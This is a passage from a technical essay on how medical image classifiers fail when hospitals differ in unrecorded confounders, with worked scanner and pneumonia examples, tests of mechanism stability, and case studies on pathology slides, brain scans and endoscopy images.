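With the true prevalence, the corrected odds are twice the true odds in both columns (1 to 3 instead of 1 to 6 in the first), because the likelihood ratio at site a is twice that at site b. For films without the flag, the corrected chance of disease is too low. At a prevalence of 10%, it is 1.6% instead of the true 5.3%.

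The estimated prevalence adds a second error. At a prevalence of 10%, 52.5% of the films at site b have the flag, and EM looks for the prevalence π that would produce this share under the rates from site a:

0.525 = 0.9 · π + 0.3 · (1 − π)

Solving the equation gives 37.5%. Most of the additional flags come from healthy patients on scanner 1, but the equation has no term for scanners, so these flags count as evidence of disease. The method is still better than no correction, but the improvement is only from 75% to 64.3%.

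If half the patients at site b are sick, the prevalence is the same as at site a, so no correction for prevalence is needed. But EM estimates a prevalence of 54.2%, because 62.5% of the films have the flag instead of the expected 60%. For flagged films, it then raises a prediction that was already too high, so the hospital would have done better to leave the classifier alone. EM makes this error at every prevalence between 40% and 67%.

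The error in the estimate depends on the prevalence because sick and healthy patients contribute to it in proportion to their numbers. If s_e and h_e are the flag rates among sick and healthy patients at site e, then

estimated π − true π = [π · (s_b − s_a) + (1 − π) · (h_b − h_a)] / (s_a − h_a)

EM can estimate the prevalence correctly even when its predictions are wrong. In the example, the first difference is negative and the second positive, and they cancel at a prevalence of about 57%. EM would then estimate the prevalence correctly but still give a flagged film an 80% chance of disease instead of 67%.

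If another hospital with the same two scanners used scanner 1 for all its sick patients and scanner 2 for all its healthy ones, the likelihood ratio of a flag would be 95 to 20, or 4.75. With the reverse assignment, the flag would appear on 70% of films in both groups and give no information about the disease. Reddy and colleagues simulate a case in which the relation reverses. The outcome rises with the input at every site, but the average of an unobserved confounder differs between sites, and a linear regression on the pooled data has a negative slope.

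Adaptation has also done harm with real measurements. In Choi's air-pollution data, correcting the prediction intervals for the shift from spring to autumn lowered their coverage, the share that contain the true value. It also narrowed them slightly, from 0.54 to 0.50 on the logarithmic scale of the outcome, when they should have become much wider. Intervals calibrated on labelled autumn data had to be 0.86 wide to reach 89.9% coverage. An omitted influence on the sensors is only one possible cause.

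### When the film reveals the scanner

A flag alone doesn't show which scanner took the film, but a real film's contrast or a printed mark often does. The network can then take the scanner into account. Suppose every film in the example has a legible scanner stamp, while Z still contains only the projection.

At site a, 80% of the patients on scanner 1 are sick, compared with 20% of those on scanner 2. The network learns this association and gives a flagged film from scanner 1 an 84% chance of disease. At site b, where the prevalence is 10%, only 19 of the 397 flagged films from scanner 1 (4.8%) come from sick patients. Correcting with the true prevalence lowers the prediction from 84% to 38%. If the prevalence is instead estimated from the unlabelled films, the estimate is 47%, and the correction lowers the prediction only to 83%.

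The errors are larger than before because the correction uses the prevalence among all AP patients, while the network has learned a separate prevalence for each scanner, which nothing removes. If Z contained the scanner, the correction would replace the 80% from site a with 3.6%, the prevalence among scanner 1's patients at site b, and give the correct result of 4.8%. A confounder omitted from Z can therefore still affect the predictions. If it is visible in the film, the network uses it as a shortcut, as Janizek and colleagues' pneumonia models used the projection.

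### A perfect fit to the wrong answer

A hospital that adapts a classifier with unlabelled films might check the result by comparing those films with what the estimated prevalence predicts. With the flag alone, the fit at site b is perfect in both columns of the table. An estimated prevalence of 37.5% implies that 0.9 · 0.375 + 0.3 · 0.625, or 52.5%, of the films have the flag, which matches the observed share. The check cannot fail for any observed share between 30% and 90%, because one unknown can be set to match one number.

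Adding more films doesn't reduce the error from the scanners, but it does narrow the confidence interval around the wrong prevalence. With 10,000 unlabelled films, the 95% interval would run from about 36% to 39%, although the true prevalence is 10%. An omitted confounder differs in this respect from ordinary estimation error, which shrinks with more data. For Gaussian models with a stable and known mechanism, Choi proves that the coverage lost by estimating the shift shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of unlabelled readings.

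Validation at the training site doesn't reveal the problem either. At site a, 75% of flagged films come from patients with the disease, so the classifier is accurate and well calibrated on new films from there.

A poor fit is more informative than a good one. When the films are stamped with their scanner, they fall into four groups instead of two, and no single prevalence matches all four shares. The estimate of 47% implies that about 5% of films are unflagged and from scanner 1, but the true share is 16%. A hospital that has counted its diagnoses would also notice a mismatch, since at a prevalence of 10% the flag should appear on 36% of its films, but it appears on 52.5%.

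However, a wrong explanation can fit even richer measurements. In the earlier example of the new city, a stable sensor and one that had started to read one unit too high both explained the readings exactly. Choi shows that these explanations belong to a continuous family. If the sensor reads half a unit too high, for example, pollution averages 1.5 instead of 2 or 1. Every explanation in the family gives the readings the same distribution, including their spread, so even a perfect match doesn't determine the pollution level unless someone first decides how far the sensor may have changed.

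A misspecified model adds another risk. If none of the candidate outcome distributions is the true one, fitting picks the one whose predicted readings are closest to the observed readings, and that distribution may still match the outcomes poorly.

### Four ways for a confounder to be missing

In the scanner example, nobody recorded the confounder at any site, so no step of the method can condition on it, including training the image network and estimating prevalence. Papers and databases can also omit a confounder in ways that leave more options for dealing with it.

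A site may record the confounder coarsely, as with Choi's four weather classes, or with clerical errors, which have a similar effect. Suppose that both hospitals in the scanner example record the scanner, but clerks enter the wrong one for 10% of films, regardless of the disease. Among films coded as scanner 1, the likelihood ratio of a flag is then 1.73 at site a and 1.31 at site b. Among films coded as scanner 2, it is 3.64 at site a and 2.60 at site b. Even with the right prevalence for each code, the corrected odds are too high by a factor of 1.3 or 1.4, depending on the code, compared with 2 when nobody records the scanner. Recording the scanner with 90% accuracy here removes only a little more than half of the error in the log-odds.

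A fairly accurate record helps so little here because site a puts few of its healthy patients on scanner 1. Of the healthy patients there whose record names scanner 1, 31% were really on scanner 2, compared with 7% at site b. The same rate of clerical error therefore produces a different mix of scanners at each site, so the mechanism given the recorded scanner isn't stable.

*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) also lists measurement noise among the reasons a model can fail at a new site even when it adjusts for the right confounders. Its models predict an animal's age from gene activity, so they too predict a cause from its effects. The paper calls generalisation to new settings "fundamentally infeasible" when confounders are unknown. That is too strong, because leaving the scanner unrecorded does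 not harm generalisation between hospitals that assign scanners in the same way.

Sometimes a record can't distinguish the values that matter, however many patients it covers. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* calls a proxy imperfect when several values of the confounder can produce the same distribution of the proxy. For example, a database might give only the manufacturer, and one manufacturer might make both scanners. Even an error-free record would then be no use for telling the scanners apart.

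Some training sites may have recorded the confounder while others didn't. GPA's placeholder could stand in for the missing values, but its meaning would then depend on which sites lack the field. If one hospital never recorded the scanner, all its films would carry the placeholder, and the network would partly learn to treat "unknown" as meaning that hospital's mix of scanners.

Filling in the missing values from the films is harder here than in Sun and colleagues' preliminary experiment. They left out confounder values within a single training distribution, but when a field is missing at a whole hospital, its values have to be filled in with a model from elsewhere. The flag alone would be a poor basis for that model. Scanner 1 took 75% of all flagged films at site a and 76% at site b (with a prevalence of 10%), so a rule learned at site a would appear to transfer well. But scanner 1 took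 84% of the flagged films of sick patients at site a and only 25% at site b, so the filled-in values would have the right overall frequency but the wrong relation to the disease.

Finally, all the training sites may have recorded the confounder while the new site lacks it. Of the four situations, the published tests of CoPA and GPA cover only this one.

### What the tests with Z withheld show

To predict without the confounder Z, Nguyen and colleagues run CoPA's network with every possible value of Z, or with ten random combinations when there are too many, and add up the results. This treats every value of Z as equally likely for a given film, so an obvious AP film is considered just as likely to be PA. They call this assumption unrealistic. The sum also uses the overall prevalence P_b(Y) in place of P_b(Y|Z). They describe the performance as tolerable, and it occasionally exceeded that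 of standard training.

GPA uses its placeholder instead. On the coloured digits, withholding the colour at the new site lowered GPA's performance by 1 to 2%, but it still did better than standard training. On the skin and chest images, the versions with and without Z also differed only slightly.

We can learn little from these results about a confounder that nobody recorded, because the networks had Z for all their training sites. The digits were also an easy case because high digits were rare in both colours at the test site. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, this made the overall frequency nearly as good as the separate frequencies for each colour. Even when the colour isn't given separately, it is still visible in the image, as sex and projection are on a chest film.

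The VinDr chest collection is a more natural test because it actually lacks ages, but age too is a variable that the network had seen in training. The comparisons on real images may also involve confounders that nobody recorded, such as the scanner or the severity of the disease. GPA's good results there suggest that any such omissions didn't cancel the benefit of correcting for prevalence at those sites. They don't show how much the omissions reduced performance, since nobody has the complete Z for comparison.

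### Why predicting without Z is label shift again

When the new site has no Z, GPA estimates only the overall prevalence P_b(Y). Its prediction is then an approximation to

P_b(Y|X) ∝ P_b(Y) · P_b(X|Y)

The sign ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to one. GPA takes the first factor from the new site's unlabelled films and the second from what the network learned in training. This is correct only if P(X|Y) is the same at the new site. That is the ordinary label shift assumption, which introducing Z was meant to replace.

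The two hospitals from the beginning differed only in who got an AP film, and both had a pneumonia rate of 10%. A film with a shadow meant a 42% chance of pneumonia at hospital A and 34% at hospital B. If a classifier from hospital A uses only whether there is a shadow, adjusting it to hospital B's true prevalence leaves its prediction at 42%, because the prevalence is the same. If EM instead estimates the prevalence from hospital B's films, the estimate is 9.2% and the prediction is 40%, still above the correct 34%.

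The error can be larger if the projection is visible in the film. A network from hospital A gives an AP film with a shadow a 67% chance of pneumonia, and correcting for overall prevalence doesn't change that estimate. The true figure at hospital B is 25%. At a site that didn't record the confounder, its visibility helps only if the method infers it from the film and then corrects for P_b(Y|Z), as TTLSA in effect does by estimating the joint frequencies of Y and Z.

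### Experiments that leave variables out

A direct test of omission would be to train a method such as CoPA twice on the same films, with and without a known confounder, and compare the results at a hospital where that confounder is distributed differently. Nguyen and colleagues made a similar comparison only for standard training, using the synthetic data with and without Z as an input, and found no consistent difference. But standard training doesn't correct for prevalence, so their comparison doesn't show how omitting Z would affect a method that does.

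Reddy and colleagues come closer, using tabular data instead of images. Their benchmarks cover subjects such as hospital readmission, income and food stamps, in which the sites differ. The variables in each benchmark form three nested sets: those that are clearly causes of the label, those that are at least arguably causes, and all of them. The table gives the average accuracy of XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, for each set.

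| Variables used | Accuracy at the training sites | Accuracy at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Clear causes only | 81.2% | 69.9% |
| Clear and arguable causes | 84.8% | 76.7% |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% |

Keeping only the clear causes lowers performance by 4.0 percentage points at the training sites and 7.1 at new ones. Part of the drop comes from discarding information, which hurts performance at every site. The additional 3.1 points at new sites fit Reddy and colleagues' explanation that the other variables carry information about unobserved confounders whose distribution differs between sites.

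The evidence is indirect, though. No one knows which of the deleted variables act as confounders, and almost all the gain at new sites comes from the arguable causes. A neural network did slightly worse at new sites with all the variables (73.3%) than with the clear and arguable causes (73.8%). In most of these tasks the inputs cause the label, which is the opposite of diagnosis from a film. The experiment also included no correction with P(Y|Z), so it can't show whether such a correction is harmful when a confounder is missing.

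### The spectrum effect

The spectrum effect is the same failure in medical tests, and the evidence for it is much older. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out that studies of a diagnostic test can misrepresent how it will perform in practice if they include too narrow a range of patients. According to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, they observed that sensitivity and specificity could differ with the severity and location of the disease and with the patients' clinical features.

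Sensitivity is an average over the local mix of patients, just as the flag rate is an average over the local mix of scanners. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* points out that the usual definition of sensitivity doesn't specify which population the patients belong to.

Usher-Smith and colleagues also list likelihood ratios among the measures that vary with the prevalence and distribution of disease. The differences can be large. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a meta-analysis of magnetic resonance scans for ruptured silicone breast implants, in which a measure of accuracy was 14 times as high in studies of women with symptoms as in studies of women without them. The measure must be an odds ratio, since a percentage could hardly rise that much.

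The group without the disease can also be a hidden mix of patients. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* notes that specificity depends on what other conditions these patients have. A flag for pneumonia will give more false alarms at a hospital where many of the patients without pneumonia have heart failure or lung cancer. In the scanner example, the change among patients without the disease caused most of the error in the estimated prevalence when the disease was rare, because they made up nine in ten patients.

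Researchers first called these differences "spectrum bias". Many now prefer "spectrum effect", because a figure from a narrow group of patients can be correct for that group. The error is in applying the figure to a different group, as when a hospital uses site a's likelihood ratio at site b.

Some researchers concluded that a test's accuracy depends on too many factors to be predictable, and proposed reporting the probability of disease after the test instead. But that probability also varies by site. After a flag, it was 75% at site a and 14.3% at site b. Others recommended reporting how accuracy varies between subgroups of patients, which STARD, a set of reporting standards for diagnostic studies, endorsed. Reporting by subgroup has the same effect as adding the subgroup variable to Z, and it too works only for recorded variables.

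## Checking the assumption, and what real sites show

Labelled films from two hospitals are enough to test whether the mechanism is the same at both. The assumption implies that X is independent of E given Y and Z, so we test whether, among patients with the same disease status and projection, we can tell the hospital from the film.

### Telling the sites apart

In practice, one can train a classifier to predict the hospital from the film, separately for each combination of Y and Z. By Bayes' rule, the correct odds for hospital b against hospital a are

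P(E=b|X,Y,Z) / P(E=a|X,Y,Z) = [P_b(X|Y,Z) / P_a(X|Y,Z)] · [P(E=b|Y,Z) / P(E=a|Y,Z)]

The last bracket depends only on how many such films each hospital supplied. If the mechanism is stable, the first bracket equals one for every film, and no classifier can do better on new films than someone who knows only those counts.

In the example of the unrecorded scanner, the flag appears on 90% of sick patients' AP films at site a and 75% at site b. With equal numbers of films from each site, a classifier that answers "a" for flagged films and "b" for the rest is right 57.5% of the time. Among healthy patients, where the rates are 30% and 50%, answering "b" for flagged films and "a" for the rest is right 60% of the time. Both accuracies are above the 50% expected from guessing, so the assumption fails for this Z, even though each scanner works the same way at both sites.

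Leaving out part of Z can produce a false alarm. Hospitals A and B differ only in who gets an AP film, so the mechanism is stable given disease and projection. But a shadow appears on 84% of pneumonia films at one hospital and 66% at the other. A classifier that compared pneumonia films without regard to projection would identify the hospital correctly 59% of the time, which would wrongly suggest that the mechanism had changed.

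The test needs a fair number of films in every combination. In the scanner example, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the difference between 90% and 75% only about a quarter of the time with 20 sick patients from each site, and about 80% of the time with 100 from each.

### A test for each variable

Schrouff and colleagues avoid splitting the data into combinations by weighting the cases instead. Their procedure tests each variable in a causal graph for a direct effect of the site:

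1. Draw the graph and list the direct causes of the variable under test. For an image, these are the disease and the confounders.
2. Divide each site's data into two parts, one for computing weights and one for the test itself.
3. Draw a random sample from each part.
4. Using the first part, train a model to tell the sites apart from the direct causes alone. Use its output to weight the cases in the second part so that the causes have the same distribution at both sites.
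5. Compare the weighted average of the variable at the two sites with a t-statistic.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times, and test whether the t-statistics average zero.

For the pneumonia patients at hospitals A and B, the weights would make AP and PA films count equally. The share of films with a shadow would then be 75% at both hospitals instead of 84% and 66%, and the false alarm would disappear.

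An image has too many pixels to compare one by one, so Schrouff and colleagues replace each image with the output of a model trained at the first site to predict the label. When they split one data set at random, the procedure falsely detected a shift about 5% of the time, as intended. When they removed some younger patients with a particular skin condition, it correctly detected shifts in age and label.

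They then applied it to a model that recognises 26 common skin conditions from photographs. The training cases came from an American teledermatology service, and the new site's 1,843 cases came from Colombia. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the American data and 12.86 points in the Colombian data.

The tests found a difference at every level. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40. Three conditions differed in frequency among patients of the same age and sex, and one dimension of the image summary differed even among those who also had the same condition. Only the last test bears on P(X|Y,Z), and it rejects a stable mechanism when Z contains only age and sex.

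It doesn't show why the images differ, but one visible difference is the number of photographs per case. Among women over 65 with one group of benign growths, the median case had three photographs in the American data and five in the Colombian data. The model averages over all of a case's photographs. The number of photographs could be added to Z, but symptoms and medical history couldn't, because the Colombian data lack them.

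A second study used intensive care records from a Boston hospital to predict which patients would stay longer than three days. The training data came from general units and the new data from cardiac units. Age, sex, existing illnesses and treatments all differed between the units. Laboratory results and vital signs did not differ significantly after the test accounted for those variables. The test didn't hold the label fixed, so this result isn't evidence for the stable-mechanism assumption. Schrouff and colleagues point out that nobody had recorded the reason for admission, which influences every variable in the graph.

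### What a pass or a failure means

A significant difference can come from a changed process or from a variable missing from Z. The same ambiguity arises in *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Reddy and Balasubramanian, 2024), which describes testing for a changed mechanism by comparing a variable's distribution given its *observed* causes. An unobserved cause can change that distribution too. Data from many sites can help tell these explanations apart. If mechanisms change independently and only at some sites, two variables that keep changing at the same sites probably share a hidden cause.

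A correction can still work when the test fails. Suppose hospital b prints its logo on every film. A classifier can then identify the hospital perfectly, so P(X|Y,Z) differs between hospitals. But the logo appears on the films of both sick and healthy patients, so it doesn't change the likelihood ratio, which is the only information the corrections use from a film. However, a network that has never seen the logo may respond to it unpredictably.

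A more direct check is to correct the classifier for a second labelled site, using that site's true prevalence, and compare the predicted probabilities with the actual frequencies. In the scanner example, this would reveal the gap between the predicted 25% and the true 14.3% for flagged films. The check detects errors that matter to the doctor, and the logo doesn't affect the result if the network doesn't use it.

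A pass is harder to interpret because the test compares only what it measures, and the averages in the procedure of Schrouff and colleagues can hide changes in opposite directions. In the scanner example, the flag is rarer among the sick at site b than at site a, but more common among the healthy. If sick and healthy patients count equally, the average rises only from 60% to 62.5%, and detecting that reliably would take several thousand films from each site. A change in image texture could also go unnoticed if the model that summarises the images doesn't respond to it. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend their method for finding problems, not for certifying stability.

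Even a perfect test covers only the hospitals in it. Suppose five hospitals, chosen at random, all turn out to have the same mechanism as the training hospital. This result would still occur 5% of the time if 45% of all hospitals had a different mechanism. With ten hospitals, it would occur 5% of the time if 26% had a different mechanism. The next hospital may also differ in a way that none of the sampled hospitals could have, such as using a detector that has just come onto the market.

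### What unlabelled data can show

A new hospital's films can show that the assumption is false even before any diagnoses are available. If the assumption holds, the films within each projection must be a mixture of the training site's films of sick and healthy patients. If the flag appears on 90% of the sick patients' films and 30% of the healthy patients' films in a projection, its rate at the new hospital must be between 30% and 90%, whatever the prevalence. A rate of 20% would contradict the assumption.

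Measurement noise sets a similar limit. In Choi's simple model of a pollution sensor, the reading is the true level plus noise with a variance of 1. Readings in a new city must therefore have a variance of at least 1, however steady the pollution is there. A variance of 0.5 over many readings would show that the sensor itself had changed.

One can check the assumption on whole films by reweighting the training films to match the estimated prevalence at the new hospital, then training a classifier to tell them from the new hospital's films within each projection. If the classifier succeeds on films it was not trained on, either the mechanism differs or the estimated prevalence is wrong. If it fails, the assumption may still be false, because a changed mechanism can produce films that exactly match the training films reweighted to a wrong prevalence, and only labels from the new site can rule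 that out.

### Air-quality sensors across seasons

Choi's carbon monoxide experiments compare shifts designed to satisfy the assumption with shifts that occurred naturally. The data are 7,344 hourly records from 347 days, and a reference instrument provided the true levels. The target coverage is 90%.

For the artificial shifts, Choi randomly assigned hours to the "old" or "new" population, with odds that depended on the weather and, in one case, also on carbon monoxide. In that case, a high carbon monoxide level made an hour more likely to join the new population in humid weather and less likely in dry weather. As shown earlier, this kind of selection preserves the mechanism. For the natural shifts, Choi divided the records by date. Each figure in the table is an average over 50 random splits of the days into training and test sets.

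| Shift | No correction | Covariate-shift correction | Stable-mechanism correction | Intervals recalibrated with labels from the new period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (artificial) | 89.4% | 89.5% | 89.4% | – |
| Weather (artificial) | 87.5% | 89.3% | 89.6% | – |
| Weather and carbon monoxide (artificial) | 86.1% | 88.5% | 90.1% | – |
| Weekdays to weekends | 86.7% | 88.7% | 89.4% | 89.2% |
| Spring to autumn 2004 | 75.1% | 73.3% | 70.8% | 89.9% |
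| Spring 2004 to spring 2005 | 43.7% | 45.1% | 49.1% | 88.6% |

In the third row, where only the frequencies changed, the stable-mechanism correction reached its target, partly by widening the intervals from an average of 0.68 without correction to 0.85 on the logarithmic scale. This result shows that the method works when its assumption holds, but we can't conclude from it that the assumption holds for sensors in use.

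Weekends are the mildest of the natural shifts. Weekdays and weekends alternate, so sensor age and season are the same for both. Coverage of 89.4% is consistent with little changing except the frequencies of pollution levels and weather.

For the two longer gaps, we can't tell from the coverage figures whether the mechanism changed, because the other causes mentioned earlier could also explain them. But Choi has the carbon monoxide levels for all periods, and so can test this directly by comparing spring and autumn sensor readings at the same carbon monoxide level and in the same weather class. This would separate a change in P(X|Y,Z) from a badly fitting model. Repeating the comparison with exact temperature and humidity would then help distinguish changed sensors from weather classes that are too broad.

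The last column shows that, between the two springs, intervals needed an average width of 1.29 to reach 88.6% coverage. Their average width was 0.37 without correction and 0.48 with the stable-mechanism correction. Nothing in the unlabelled readings led the correction to widen them to 1.29.

### Tissue slides that reveal their hospital

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public collection of tumour data that many research groups use to train cancer classifiers. It includes microscope slides from more than 140 institutions. Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023), in *Biased data, biased AI*, tested whether the institution a slide came from can be identified from its image. They passed 8,579 slides through two networks with the same architecture. DenseNet121 was trained only to classify everyday photographs, while KimiaNet was trained to classify cancers from TCGA slides. They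 then trained a small additional network to identify the institution from the numerical features each network produced.

Among the 24 institutions with the most slides, DenseNet121's features identified the right one 70% of the time, and KimiaNet's 86% of the time. These figures alone are weak evidence about the mechanism, because institutions contributed different cancers, and 57 contributed only one type, so a network could guess the institution from the tumour type.

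Dehkharghanian and colleagues therefore repeated the test within each of 30 cancer types. KimiaNet's features again identified the institution more accurately than DenseNet121's in every type, by 14 percentage points on average. For one type of lung cancer, accuracy was 78% with KimiaNet's features and 65% with DenseNet121's. Because each test holds the cancer type fixed, these results are evidence that P(X|Y) differs between institutions, which would rule out label shift.

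Whether P(X|Y,Z) differs between sites depends on which variables Z includes. The test didn't control for patient age or tumour stage, and earlier research on TCGA found that tumour stage varies between institutions. The evidence for a different process is stronger for one supplier, Indivumed. Its slides have a similar purplish stain whatever the organ, and DenseNet121's features distinguished them from other slides almost perfectly. Differences between patients are unlikely to produce the same colour in every organ. If Z omits staining, the mechanism for those slides isn't stable.

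The differences also affect searches for similar slides. In a search among 40 prostate tumours, ten slides from the University of Pittsburgh served as queries, and each returned the five most similar slides. Of these 50 results, 43 also came from Pittsburgh, compared with about ten expected by chance.

Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, asked whether classifiers use such cues. They trained networks to distinguish two types of lung cancer, first with no slides from a chosen hospital, then with that hospital's slides of only one type. More data from a hospital should normally help, but a network that learns to recognise the hospital may assign all of that hospital's slides to the only type it has seen from there.

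This seems to have happened. In one run, the network misclassified 48 of 256 slides of the withheld type when trained without any slides from the hospital. After training on that hospital's slides of the other type, it misclassified 198. Across three network designs, five arrangements of hospitals and both choices of withheld type, the error rate on the withheld type rose in all 30 comparisons, by 7 to 57 percentage points.

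Part of the rise may simply come from the overall mix of training slides. Adding slides of one type tilts the whole training set towards that type, which could raise errors on the other type at every hospital. Kheiri and colleagues tested only on slides from the chosen hospital, so their figures don't separate this general effect from one specific to that hospital. The experiment also doesn't show why the hospitals' slides look different. It deliberately changes the label frequencies and shows what a network may do with a visible difference, whether that difference comes from the stain, the scanner or the patients.

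### Does pretraining remove the hospital?

All three of Kheiri and colleagues' networks were pretrained on everyday photographs, and only their last layers were then fine-tuned on the slides. This light adaptation of a general network didn't prevent the problem. Dehkharghanian and colleagues similarly found, for the lung cancer mentioned above, that a version of KimiaNet with only its last block trained on TCGA identified the institution with 76% accuracy, almost matching the fully trained version.

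DenseNet121's 65% on the same slides is perhaps more informative, because that network was never trained on tissue slides. Features that help recognise objects in general, such as colour and fine texture, also capture stains and scanner noise. Training on medical images then made the institution easier to identify, probably because the institution was a useful predictor of the cancer.

These are fairly small networks, and much larger models pretrained on medical images may behave differently. But there are signs that MedCLIP uses the type of X-ray machine as a cue, which suggests that medical pretraining doesn't guarantee a model free of such cues. The same test can be run on any particular model's features, by holding the diagnosis and the recorded confounders fixed and checking whether a simple classifier can still identify the hospital.

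### Brain scans and changed frequencies

The ADHD-200 collection contains brain scans of people with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from eight sites. In *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism*, Sen, Borle and colleagues (2018) developed a model that diagnosed ADHD from the scans with 67.4% accuracy. They then trained a model given only each person's site, which was 66.0% accurate. On a test set of 171 people, that difference would be two or three people.

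The site is informative because the frequency of ADHD differs so much between sites. According to the paper's summary of the collection, 163 of 263 participants at New York University had ADHD, compared with 9 of 98 at Pittsburgh and none of 61 at Washington University. A stable mechanism is compatible with these changes in label frequency.

Sen and colleagues could also identify the site from features of brain activity in the scans, with 92% accuracy. This doesn't show whether the mechanism differs between sites, because they didn't hold diagnosis or age fixed, and the average age of participants ranged from about 10 at one site to nearly 18 at another.

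Their diagnostic model could have been relying almost entirely on which site each scan came from. To check, they built a test set with equal numbers of people with and without ADHD from each site, on which a model that used only the site would be right half the time. The model's accuracy was 69.9%, so the scans must contain information about ADHD beyond the site.

*A Multi-Atlas Dynamic Connectivity Transformer Fused with 4D Spatiotemporal Modeling*, which presents a newer model of autism, still uses a weaker version of this check. It reports that site identity alone gives an accuracy of 64.6%, and concludes from the model's higher accuracy that the model isn't merely exploiting the site. That conclusion is correct, but a model can beat the site-only figure and still rely on the site for part of its accuracy. A test set balanced within each site would show how much accuracy remains when site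 identity can't help.

Other papers on ADHD-200 give reasons to doubt that the mechanism is stable. According to *Seed correlation analysis based on brain region activation for ADHD diagnosis*, participants in New York had to close their eyes during the scan, while those in Peking could keep them open or closed. If eye state affects brain activity, Z needs to include it. Recorded confounders can also differ in meaning, as with the AP and PA codes earlier. *Insights into multimodal imaging classification of ADHD* notes that the sites measured IQ with different tests, so the same score may not mean the same thing at every site.

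### Bowel images after a data correction

*Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions* (Nomiya, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that classifies small patches of endoscope images. Each patch shows background or one of four kinds of lesion: low-grade precancerous changes, high-grade precancerous changes, superficially invasive cancer, or deeply invasive cancer. The training data came from a hospital in Sendai and the test data from one in Hirosaki. Both hospitals used the same main endoscope models and video system.

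The team first checked the data for faults and restored the lesion outlines of two Hirosaki images, which had been lost during processing. They also relaxed a filter that was discarding usable patches, which raised the number of Hirosaki lesion patches from 39,859 to 50,064. Differences between the hospitals remained. On the corrected data, the Sendai models recognised 89.6% of background patches and 67.5% of high-grade patches, but only 20.4% of low-grade, 30.1% of deeply invasive and 3.6% of superficially invasive ones.

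These percentages are recall for each class, and the recall of a fixed classifier depends only on P(X|Y). The difference in the share of low-grade lesions, 64% in Hirosaki and 25% in Sendai, therefore can't explain a fall in recall. The size of the fall is uncertain because the Sendai models' recalls of at least 97% on Sendai data came from a test in which overlapping patches from the same lesion could appear in both the training and validation data.

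Nomiya and colleagues also compared the network's features between the hospitals within each class, using the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.185 for superficially invasive cancer, 0.147 for deeply invasive cancer, and below 0.1 for every other class. The Hirosaki data for the two invasive classes come from only 11 and 8 lesions, so the larger values may partly reflect the particular patients sampled there.

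These results cannot show whether the mechanism changed, because the comparisons held only the class fixed. Highly magnified images made up 21.1% of the Sendai collection and 0.8% of the Hirosaki one. If Z includes magnification, P(X|Y) would differ between the sites even if the mechanism were stable. Repeating the comparison on only the unmagnified images, 570 from Sendai and 315 from Hirosaki, would show whether the difference persists.

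## When the confounder was never recorded: proxies and several sites

A hospital can't add an unrecorded variable to Z, but its records may contain something related. For example, if the hospital didn't record which patients have a chronic lung disease but asked everyone about smoking at admission, smoking history is a proxy for the disease. Proxy methods usually assume latent shift, meaning that sites differ only in the distribution of a hidden variable U, while P(X,Y|U) is the same everywhere. In most of these methods, U has a few possible values, each corresponding to a group of patients.

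If someone had recorded U in training, a correction much like the earlier one would adapt a classifier from site a to site b. It applies to the hidden groups instead of the labels:

P_b(Y|X) ∝ Σ_u P(Y|X,U=u) · P_a(U=u|X) · P_b(U=u) / P_a(U=u)

Because P(X|U) is stable, unlabelled films would be enough to estimate the last ratio, just as they were for the new prevalence under label shift. The other terms are hard to find when the training data lack U too.

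### Recovering the hidden groups

Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, use two additional variables that only the training site has to record. One is a proxy S that is unrelated to everything else once U is known. The other is a "concept" C, through which the film affects the label. Within each hidden group, the film must add no information about the label once C is known. A radiologist's report is such a concept if a doctor makes the diagnosis from the report without looking at the film.

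In an invented example, 1,000 patients at hospital a all have reports that mention a shadow, so the concept is the same for everyone. Half of them have the chronic disease, and the two groups differ as follows.

| | Without chronic disease | With chronic disease |
|---|---|---|
| Dense shadow (instead of a faint one) | 60% | 20% |
| Non-smoker | 80% | 20% |
| Diagnosed with pneumonia | 90% | 30% |

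Within each group, these three characteristics are independent. The hospital doesn't know the groups and sees only these counts:

| | Non-smokers | Smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Dense shadow | 260 patients, 222 diagnosed | 140 patients, 78 diagnosed |
| Faint shadow | 240 patients, 168 diagnosed | 360 patients, 132 diagnosed |

Write the shares of all patients as a matrix A and the shares of diagnosed patients as a matrix B, with a semicolon between rows:

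A = [0.26, 0.14; 0.24, 0.36]
B = [0.222, 0.078; 0.168, 0.132]

Each matrix is a product of matrices that nobody can observe directly:

A = F · D · G
B = F · D · Λ · G

F contains each group's rates of dense and faint shadows, and D the sizes of the groups. G contains each group's shares of non-smokers and smokers, and Λ its diagnosis rate. Multiplying B by the inverse of A removes F and D:

A⁻¹B = G⁻¹ · Λ · G = [0.94, 0.16; −0.16, 0.26]

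The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0.9 and 0.3, the diagnosis rates of the two hidden groups. Its left eigenvectors, each rescaled so that its entries add up to one, are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the groups' shares of non-smokers and smokers. The calculation doesn't show which group has the chronic disease, but the prediction sums over both groups, so it is the same either way.

The rest is simpler:

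1. Of the 400 patients with a dense shadow, 65% are non-smokers. If π is the share from the first group, then 0.65 = 0.8 · π + 0.2 · (1 − π), so π is 75%. Doing the same for faint shadows gives the size of each group and its rate of dense shadows.
2. Suppose 24% of the films at hospital b show a dense shadow. Then 0.24 = 0.6 · π + 0.2 · (1 − π), so only 10% of its patients belong to the first group.
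3. The correction formula gives the first group a weight of 0.1/0.5 and the second a weight of 0.9/0.5. The chance of a pneumonia diagnosis after a dense shadow is 45% at hospital b, compared with 75% at hospital a.
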